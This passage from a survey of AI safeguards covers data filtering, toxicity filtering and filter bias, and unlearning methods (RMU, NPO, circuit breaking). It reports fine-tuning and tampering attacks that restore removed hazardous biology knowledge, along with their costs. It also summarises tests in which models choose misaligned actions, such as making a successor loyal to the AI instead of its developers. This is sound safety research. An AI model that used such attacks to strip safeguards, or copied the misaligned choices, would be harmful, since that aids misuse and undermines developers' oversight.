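For the same loss of medical ability, both kinds of token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. To measure the medical loss, the researchers calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, this was less than 1/7,000 of the computation used to train it with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

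The model trained with token removal scored near chance on two medical exams, and one of its answers described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". But it scored about as well as the unfiltered model on general science and the humanities.

The 7,000-fold figure describes how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, not how much computation an attacker needs to teach it. When the researchers fine-tuned their largest models on medical text, the one with token removal needed 13 times as much text as one protected by RMU, a leading unlearning method, to catch up with an unfiltered model. The model with masking needed 3 times as much, and the one with document filtering only 1.5 times.

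Filtering could make a model harder to control if the model has to understand a subject to recognize questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model with token removal refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions. The model with document filtering learned the task poorly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think token removal makes the task easy because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Token removal would be less useful for finer distinctions, since filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

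#### When the labels are wrong

Token filtering is sensitive to labeling errors. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and deliberately raising the error rate even slightly made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text. A large enough model may still learn the retain domain from what is left, although in their tests more aggressive filters also reduced performance on that domain more.

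*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a way around this choice. During pretraining, its method confines what the model learns from labeled dangerous text to a chosen subset of the weights, which the developer later erases. Some of what the model learns from unlabeled dangerous documents apparently ends up in those weights too. When some labels were wrong, the method removed dangerous knowledge more thoroughly than filtering did. Maiwald and colleagues note another advantage. One training run yields two models, so the developer can give trusted users the version with the knowledge and release the other.

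### Proteins and genomes

Models trained on biological sequences allow a cleaner test of filtering than models trained on text, because databases already record which organism each sequence comes from. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict hidden letters in these strings, and researchers can use it to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein.

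Maiwald and colleagues trained such models with the ESM-2 design, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, about 4.8% of the data. Narrower filters removed only some viruses. The filtered models performed about as well on other proteins but worse on viral ones, and the loss grew with model size. The correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model. Filtering out viral proteins reduced that gain to 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size as much as the unfiltered ones.

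Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive case, predicting hidden letters with the largest model, took between 12 and 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. A model about a fifth of that size would have cost around $15. Larger models learned more from each step of fine-tuning, but they had more performance to recover and so needed more data overall.

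The researchers also tested whether a model could use the data that remained after filtering to work out what had been removed. It mostly couldn't. When they removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mainly on those families, so the model hadn't learned much about them from the remaining viruses, and the filter hadn't made it worse on viruses in general.

Predicting the effects of mutations was a partial exception. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap. Some rules about how mutations affect proteins presumably apply to both viral and non-viral proteins. However, the unfiltered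 model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead.

#### Filters in released models

Developers of biological models have already relied on filtering. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the protein model ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that this made it much worse at predicting viral mutations but hardly affected its other predictions. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi.

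Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether fine-tuning could undo Evo 2's data exclusion. It restored some of the missing ability in 0.7 to 29 hours on one H100. Training on some viruses helped the model predict held-out close relatives, but helped much less with more distant ones. An attacker might therefore not need all the missing genomes, though a few unrelated examples wouldn't be enough.

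Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2 still contained some relevant information despite the filter. Its predictions about mutations in human viruses were barely better than chance. But when the researchers trained a simple linear model on Evo 2's internal activity, using a few thousand measurements, the linear model's predictions were about as good as those of a protein model trained without a filter. Part of the information required for these predictions apparently came from Evo 2's general knowledge of genetics. A developer who tested only Evo 2's outputs would have missed that information. The linear model's predictions were still only modestly accurate, and Wei and colleagues say their results don't show a real-world threat.

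In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes and improved some of its abilities. Neither study could compare the result with an unfiltered Evo 2, so it isn't clear how much of the ability lost to filtering was recovered by fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues trained their own pairs of models to find out.

### How much protection does a filter give?

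Filtering resists tampering better than any other safeguard for open-weight models, but the alternatives are very weak. Maiwald and colleagues based their low estimate of the cost of undoing filtering on one of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks, which would take about 10 hours on a single H200 chip and cost $50. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run several thousand.

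Measurements of tamper resistance also depend heavily on the test. Glarou and Jaggi counted how much medical text each of their largest models needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

| Safeguard | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens |
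| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens |

The first figure is about 3,000 times smaller than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. The models differed in size and subject, and the measure of recovery probably also matters. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its style and common vocabulary, but it needs a particular fact to answer a specialist question. Developers should therefore compare safeguards only within one study and choose a measure close to the behavior they want to prevent.

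Computing costs should rise with model size. If 305 million tokens were also enough for a model a hundred times larger than O'Brien and colleagues', the attack would cost about $5,000, which might deter a casual user but not a well-funded group. Rathi and Radford warn that larger models might also learn dangerous material from the few documents a filter misses. The language models in these experiments had at most 7 billion weights, so the results can't establish how filtering works in the largest current models.

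#### Is the missing data the real barrier?

O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main difficulty may be finding the right text. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, thousands of times more than the computing for one attack. The researchers suggest that a good set of training documents might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in.

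This argument is weak for proteins and genomes, since most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, argues that filtering slows or deters people who misuse open-weight biological models but doesn't block them.

It is stronger for text, but a filter is only useful against knowledge that was in the pretraining data, and most of that data comes from the public internet, where an attacker can often download the same pages. Even the papers in WMDP's forget domain came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. Selecting them took the most work, but a classifier that selects documents for removal could also select documents for retraining. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code but withheld the documents it removed.

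The barrier is therefore largely the expertise needed to choose the documents and run the training. AI systems may be lowering that barrier. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an attacker can ask a capable AI agent to do the engineering. The remaining obstacle would then be mostly cost. An agent might also help select the documents, although a model that refused such requests or lacked the relevant knowledge would be less useful.

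Restricting access to the data would make filtering more durable. Maiwald and colleagues consider this option promising for proteins, because their models needed data from a virus family to predict that family well. It could work for new, unpublished sequences, but not for those already widely available.

Filtering can also be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined attacker. A company that keeps its weights private can filter as a second line of defense, in case someone gets past its classifiers. Rathi and Radford suggest that such a company could offer the filtered model to the public and train the missing knowledge back in for approved users. This use benefits from filtering being easy to reverse.

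The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. Casper and colleagues add that it is unclear how well filtering would work where harmful and useful knowledge overlap closely. Someone who defends computer networks, for example, needs to know much of what an attacker knows.

### What developers disclose

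By 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed or how they checked the result. In 2026, Casper and colleagues found that model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe their models, still often omitted the amount of data filtered and the computation used for filtering.

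These omissions make it hard to explain why filters succeed or fail. Casper and colleagues cite research that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, even though O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues had reduced models' knowledge of similar subjects. The classifier, the threshold or the amount of text removed might explain the difference, but outsiders can't tell without those details. Chen and colleagues disclose more about their classifiers than most model cards do, but they describe the size of their models only as "medium" and don't say whether Anthropic used the filter for any released version of Claude.

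The developers of Evo 2 named the category of genomes they had left out, so Wei and colleagues could test the model on those viruses. An attacker could use the same information to choose what to put back, but could probably guess this for public genomes anyway. Outside researchers have much less information for testing a model when the developer writes in the model card only that harmful text was filtered.

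## Filtering out toxic and harmful examples

Developers also filter pretraining data to influence how a model behaves. For example, Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from its training text, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They then trained a separate copy of the model on safety principles and used it as one of two teachers for the final version.

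Bad conduct is harder to filter out of a model's training data than specialized facts. Only a few documents explain how to modify a particular virus, and a model can't easily work out the method from the rest of its training text. But it can learn what an insult is from novels, news reports and advice columns, and compose one from ordinary words. It can also develop a tendency to comply with harmful requests, because it learns to follow instructions from millions of harmless examples.

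A model may also need to recognize bad conduct to avoid it. An early study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), found that developers had to choose between reducing toxic output and improving a model's ability to identify toxic text. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of these choices about pretraining data but didn't eliminate them.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that recognizes toxicity better is also easier to control. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small language model, on the same 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They then varied how much text they added from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, from 0% to 25% of the training data.

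The researchers then steered the models, which is a form of output constraint. They trained linear classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of small components called attention heads. As the models generated text, the researchers shifted the activity of the 30 most informative heads away from toxicity. An automated rater scored the models' responses to two sets of prompts from 0 to 100.

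| Pretraining text | Steering | Toxicity (ToxiGen) | Toxicity (Real Toxicity Prompts) | Prediction error on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

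Without steering, the 4chan posts made the model more toxic. With weak steering, the model trained on them was much less toxic than the clean model, and steering raised prediction error by almost the same amount in both. The advantage was less consistent with stronger steering. Medium steering of the 4chan model raised prediction error about as much as strong steering of the clean model, and gave a much better score on ToxiGen but a slightly worse one on Real Toxicity Prompts. Adding more than 10% of 4chan text made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered clean model.

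Li and colleagues think the posts help because they give the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. The researchers measured this overlap, or entanglement, as

Entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity overlaps heavily with an unrelated concept, steering away from toxicity also disturbs the other concept. In a tiny artificial network, the researchers found that a rare concept became less entangled as they added more examples of it.

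The benefit also depended on the type of constraint. With fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, including 10% 4chan text in pretraining lowered the ToxiGen score only from 39.3 to 37.6. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers, it lowered the score from 38.9 to 27.5. A developer who plans to release a model without any such training still has good reason to filter, because the unsteered 4chan model was the most toxic in the table.

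### Training only on safe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which filtering worked worse than not filtering. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. They then fine-tuned every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, after which nearly all attempts to get harmful answers failed. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens refusals, and tested them again.

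| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rephrased unsafe text | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| With harmfulness tags as well | About 8% |

The rephrased text kept the information but put it in a safer context. For instance, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. For the most harmful material, the researchers wrote dialogues in which someone refuses a request and explains why, then turned the dialogues into educational articles.

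For the last row, the researchers inserted a special tag at random points in unsafe text. When the finished model writes, a program compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. This works only if the model has learned to associate the tag with unsafe text. When they introduced the tag during fine-tuning instead of pretraining, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

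Maini and colleagues conclude that a model trained without unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. However, selecting only the safest text also removes a lot of factual material, so the 5-point increase might partly result from the model learning fewer facts. The improvements from adding text are larger and easier to interpret.

### Knowledge and tendencies

These results seem to conflict with the success of filtering out dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on the models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered versions didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that deletion works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance, because a model may need examples of a tendency to learn to resist it.

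O'Brien and colleagues present this as speculation. One apparent counterexample is the model that knew less medicine after token removal but became better at refusing medical questions.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues that recognizing toxicity is a different task. Most words in a toxic remark also appear in harmless text, so the model has to judge how the speaker is using them, not just notice unfamiliar words. If this explanation is right, the refusal results support the distinction between knowledge and tendencies.

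### Stories about misbehaving AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge because it reduced a tendency by filtering. Pretraining text includes many stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. A model that learns how AI systems behave from this text might imitate them when a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant.

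The researchers used O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model as a baseline and trained variants of it. For one variant, they removed most discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent nonhuman characters, which eliminated 9.3% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. For two others, they kept the original text and added artificial documents, equal to about 1% of the training tokens, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

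They tested the models with 4,174 scenarios, each offering a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the current AI's goals. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not in the other 1,503.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
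|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering can therefore change a tendency, at least in these tests, but adding good examples had a much larger effect. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. Tice and colleagues note that many of the good examples show an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, while a model trained on filtered text has almost no examples of AI facing such choices.

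The differences shrank but did not disappear after the researchers trained all the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. After this training, the model given bad examples did better than the unfiltered one. This resembles the 4chan result, though the researchers aren't sure why it happened.

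Good examples are also easier to add late. When the researchers added them only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, the model made bad choices 15.2% of the time after further training, compared with 13.2% when they added the examples throughout. A developer can therefore try this on an existing model. The added text lowered average scores on seven general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

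The scenarios are a limited test of behavior. Choosing at random would give 50% bad choices, so the unfiltered model's 45% doesn't show a strong preference for misbehavior. The models chose between two written options instead of taking actions, and were too small for realistic tests of deception or sabotage. The filter also removed neutral and positive discussion of AI, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of removing negative text.

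Filtering the smaller datasets used after pretraining has had mixed results. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) filtered 1,000 conversations that had already passed content moderation, removing those it predicted would cause misbehavior. On multiple-choice tests, this filter led to the smallest increase in misbehavior for all four models, though an ordinary classifier tied with it on one. But on a broader test of GPT-4.1, the misbehavior score rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without filtering, a difference within the margin of error. Removing half the conversations at random led to a rise of 0.21.

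### Whose text the filters remove

Toxicity filters also make mistakes that affect some groups more than others. An early filter used to clean C4 removed any page containing a term on a word list. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that it disproportionately removed text in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and that the filtering was associated with fewer mentions of minority identities. O'Brien and colleagues cite this study and another 2021 study by Xu and colleagues as evidence of cultural bias in content moderation.

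In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues used a classifier to identify documents in African American Language. They found 447,032 in C4 without the word list and 280,604 with it, so the list removed about 37% of these documents, compared with about 8% of all documents. They also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

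These counts are approximate because the classifier makes many errors. Three native speakers checked samples and found features of African American Language in fewer than half of the documents the classifier had identified. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Keeping more text would also not guarantee a fair portrayal. The reviewers judged that about a quarter of the documents left after filtering reinforced stereotypes, although they often disagreed about which ones.

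*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filters on web pages that mentioned people listed in Wikidata, a public database. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Other word lists and toxicity classifiers also tended to remove more mentions of women. Some of this difference came from removing pornography, as the Western women whose mentions the filters removed most often were pornographic actors.

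Toxicity filters can flag different sentences. One classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences another had flagged. Quality filters can't replace them, because a filter trained to select pages resembling Wikipedia kept about 90% of the sentences the other filters flagged as harmful.

#### Correcting the balance

A developer who knows how a filter has skewed the training data can partly correct the skew, as OpenAI did in 2022 with its text-to-image model DALL·E 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering out violent and sexual images reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and "man" by 6%. When asked for pictures of "a ceo", a model trained on the filtered data produced almost only men, a stronger bias than before filtering.

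OpenAI corrected this by giving more weight to the kinds of images that the filters had made rarer. In its example, a collection starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, twice as many cats as dogs remain. Counting each dog twice in training restores the balance.

To do this without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or unfiltered collection. It then gave each remaining image the weight

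P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

In the example, the classifier would give a dog a 60% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, so its weight would be 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A cat would get a weight of 0.75, half as much. OpenAI used a simple classifier because a powerful one could have learned exactly what the filters removed instead of recognizing broad categories.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values. Caption words are only a rough measure of bias in the images, and reweighting can't restore a kind of image that the filter has removed completely.

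OpenAI relied less on deletion for the next version. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones, partly to reduce the bias against generating women. An early version could still produce sexual images, so OpenAI added a classifier to check the finished pictures. The early version also tended to show people who were white, young and female, so the company had ChatGPT rewrite users' requests to describe a more diverse range of people.

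## Removing knowledge from a trained model

Filtering the training data can't fix a problem that a developer discovers only when testing the finished model. Bogen and colleagues point out that retraining without the unwanted data often costs too much, and many developers couldn't do it anyway because they build on a model that another company pretrained. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) add in *The WMDP Benchmark* that customers who fine-tune a model through its provider's service may reintroduce hazardous knowledge, so the provider may want a method it can apply after fine-tuning.

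Most unlearning methods fine-tune the existing model, which takes far less compute than training a new one. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion weights to unlearn hazardous biology, using 1,600 short passages from the domain to be forgotten. Those passages total less than a million tokens, while pretraining uses trillions.

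Much of this research relies on WMDP, the benchmark whose papers and questions O'Brien and colleagues used to build and test their filter. Its makers wanted a public test of hazardous knowledge that didn't spread it, so experts wrote questions about the precursors, neighbors and components of dangerous information. The makers also withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones.

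### Training in reverse

The oldest approach runs ordinary training backwards. Pretraining adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, which means lowering the loss −log p(text). Gradient ascent adjusts them to raise that loss on the forget data, which is the same as lowering

log p(forget text)

This quantity has no lower limit. Cutting a passage's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million earns as much as cutting it from certainty to one in a thousand. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the passage, and Ren and colleagues note that this can badly damage the rest of the model's abilities. Developers usually add a second term that rewards the model for predicting text from the retain domain:

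Loss = log p(forget text) − λ × log p(retain text)

This version is called gradient difference, and λ sets how much weight the retained text gets. Negative preference optimization (NPO) deals with the missing limit directly. If r is the passage's current probability divided by its original probability, the NPO loss is

(2/β) × log(1 + rᵝ)

The developer chooses β. The loss approaches zero as r does, so reducing r further gains little. With β = 1, NPO initially pushes as hard as gradient ascent, but its push falls to 18% of that strength once the passage is a tenth as probable as it was at the start.

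### Scrambling the model's internal activity

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, and the next layer works from that list. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced, replaces the list with noise when the text is hazardous:

1. Choose a layer and a random direction u, which stays the same throughout.
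2. Run forget text through the model, and penalize the distance between the layer's activity and a large multiple of u.
3. Run ordinary text through the model, and penalize any difference from the original model's activity.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce both penalties, and repeat.

*unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, writes the two penalties in symbols. With a weight α on the second, the loss is

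‖a′ − c·u‖² on forget text + α × ‖a′ − a‖² on retain text

Here, a is the original model's activity at the chosen layer, a′ is the new model's activity, and c is the large multiple. On hazardous text, the later layers receive something close to c·u, which contains almost no information about the question.

RMU does well on ordinary tests. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that an RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 64.4% for the original model and 25% for guessing. The RMU version's general knowledge score was only slightly lower than the original's, at 57.1% compared with 58.1%.

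An average like that can hide damage to neighboring subjects. An earlier version of the WMDP paper tested a related method called CUT, which shifts the model's activity on hazardous text away from that of an "expert" on the topic and toward that of a "novice". Zephyr-7B's score in college biology fell only from 65.3% to 64.6%, but its score in introductory virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, no better than guessing. In a larger model, the computer security score fell from 84% to 46%. The retain text came from Wikipedia, so little of it trained the model to retain its knowledge of these subjects. Li and colleagues had also collected retain text on biology and computer security, but found that CUT worked better with text unlike the forget data.

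### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking also changes the model's internal activity, but doesn't push it toward a random target. Zou, Phan and colleagues designed it to stop harmful replies of any kind (*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, 2024), and other researchers have since used it to unlearn hazardous knowledge.

The method needs examples of harmful replies, which are hard to get from a model that already refuses harmful requests. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from their examples, so that the model would process the harmful replies without first refusing. They put ordinary conversations in the retain set, along with examples of refusals so that the model would keep refusing.

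Training then makes the new model's activity on harmful text as unlike the original model's as possible. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

Loss = s × max(0, cos(a, a′)) on harmful text + k × ‖a′ − a‖ on retain text

The maximum is there because activity at right angles to the original is already useless for writing the harmful reply, so there is no reason to push it further. Training starts with the weight s at its highest and the weight k at zero, so it concentrates on disruption at first. The two weights are equal by the end, which gives the model time to recover its ordinary abilities.

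Zou and colleagues argue that this is more general than training against known attacks, because countless prompts might produce a harmful reply, but the developer only needs to cover the harmful replies themselves. Across a range of attacks that the models hadn't been trained against, the average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in a version of Llama 3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% in a version of Mistral. Scores for conversation hardly changed.

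### Is the knowledge gone or hidden?

The Center for AI Safety, which helped create WMDP, announced that unlearning methods, unlike existing safeguards, "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". Some evidence supported this. An automated search for prompts that would make the model answer a hazardous question succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, but the CUT model still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps. Li and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to read the answers from the unlearned model's internal activity, and these did only slightly better than chance.

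Failing to recover knowledge with prompts, or to detect it with a linear classifier, is not strong evidence that it was removed. A better search might find a prompt that works, and a linear classifier can miss knowledge that is in the weights but doesn't show in the model's activations. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that RMU models pass the classifier test even though people have found prompts that recover the knowledge.

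Another way to test whether knowledge remains is to fine-tune the model on the forget data and count the steps until it answers correctly. If it takes very few, the knowledge was probably still there. But the forget data contain the answers, so some of the improvement comes from teaching the model again, and nobody knows how many steps would distinguish retained knowledge from relearning.

Deeb and Roger avoid this by testing the model on facts they didn't retrain it on. They begin with a strict definition of removal, using the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If an unlearning method has really removed the answer, the weights should look the same as they would have if the true answer had been 1949. In symbols, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y is zero:

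I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they estimate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of them.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Learning the years of 628 events doesn't teach a model the years of 157 others. If the model gets those 157 right after retraining on the 628, the years must already have been in its weights. Retraining only reversed a general change that had kept the model from giving any of the answers.

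The reasoning depends on the facts being independent. Deeb and Roger checked this with made-up birthdays for made-up people. A model that had never seen the birthdays was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

#### What retraining recovered

They tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The facts were the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They compared each unlearned model with the original after giving both the same retraining:

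Recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts / original model's accuracy on held-out facts

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%. This rate counts correct guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge was recovered. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is still 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

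Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, retraining still recovered much of the knowledge it was meant to forget.

The made-up birthdays were an exception. The model had to be taught these by fine-tuning before they could be unlearned. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but it stayed high after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. Several benchmarks test unlearning on invented facts like these, so they may overstate how thoroughly the methods remove knowledge from pretraining.

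The test can prove that knowledge remains but not that it is gone, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. Deeb and Roger checked how serious this problem was by building a model that certainly still contained the facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, while preserving others. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining returned it to 83%. The test also doesn't work for skills such as coding, which don't divide into independent facts.

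#### Recovery from harmless training

Łucki and colleagues used less data, fine-tuning each protected version of Zephyr-7B on 10 passages from the retain domain and none from the forget domain. For comparison, they included a model trained to refuse the same hazardous questions. They scored refusing models by the answer to which each model assigned the highest probability, so a refusal didn't automatically count as a lack of knowledge.

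| Safeguard | Score on hazardous biology | After fine-tuning on 10 harmless passages | After editing internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% |

With 1,000 passages, all three models recovered completely. The last column gives even clearer evidence that the knowledge was still there, because its results required no training. They came from finding the directions in which each safeguard had shifted the model's activity and removing them while the model ran. For RMU, this restored the score completely.

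RMU did worse than refusal training on both tests, though it was meant to be the more thorough safeguard. It hid the knowledge better from a method that reads answers off the intermediate layers, but that knowledge was easier to restore. This may be partly because RMU's change is small and concentrated. Łucki and colleagues traced much of its effect to 0.9% of the weights, and deleting those weights raised the score to 54%.

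Unlearning can fail as a safeguard by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data can restore the removed knowledge. A company that downloads an unlearned model and fine-tunes it on its own documents may restore hazardous knowledge without knowing it.

#### Eight methods compared

Che and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing eight methods on a version of Llama 3. They first gave each a score for how well it appeared to work:

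Unlearning score = (drop in hazardous knowledge − drop in general ability) / (original hazardous knowledge − chance)

Circuit breaking scored highest, where a perfect method would score 1. It lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 70% to 26% and general ability by about 0.01, so its score was (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96. The researchers then attacked every model with prompts and by tampering (changing its weights or internal activity). Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

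| Method | Hazardous biology | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Circuit breaking resisted prompt attacks very well but failed almost completely against tampering. For six of the eight methods, a single step of fine-tuning raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Such a fast recovery is hard to explain as new learning. However, some of these attacks used biology papers from the forget domain, so they are weaker evidence against new learning than Deeb and Roger's experiment.

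TAR, which prepares a model for tampering by simulating attacks during training, was the only method that resisted. But the resulting model often struggled to write fluently, so it isn't clear that it had much ability left to protect. Casper and colleagues report that methods able to withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to greatly reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency. Another method meant to slow down fine-tuning adds noise to the model's representations of harmful text. Deeb and Roger tested it and recovered the knowledge by trying more training settings.

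Tampering tests can be useful even to a company that never releases its weights. On 64 of 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute also tried a secret prompt attack, which fine-tuning matched or beat on 60 models. A company can't try every prompt its users might think of, but it can fine-tune its own model and treat the result as a cautious estimate of what prompts might extract.

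### Would a filter do as well?

If unlearning mostly changes what a model outputs, a developer might get the same result by leaving the model alone and screening its requests. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing fine-tuning-based unlearning with two simple output constraints, prompt instructions and filters. The constraints achieved comparable results on common unlearning benchmarks and didn't require collecting examples or fine-tuning the model.

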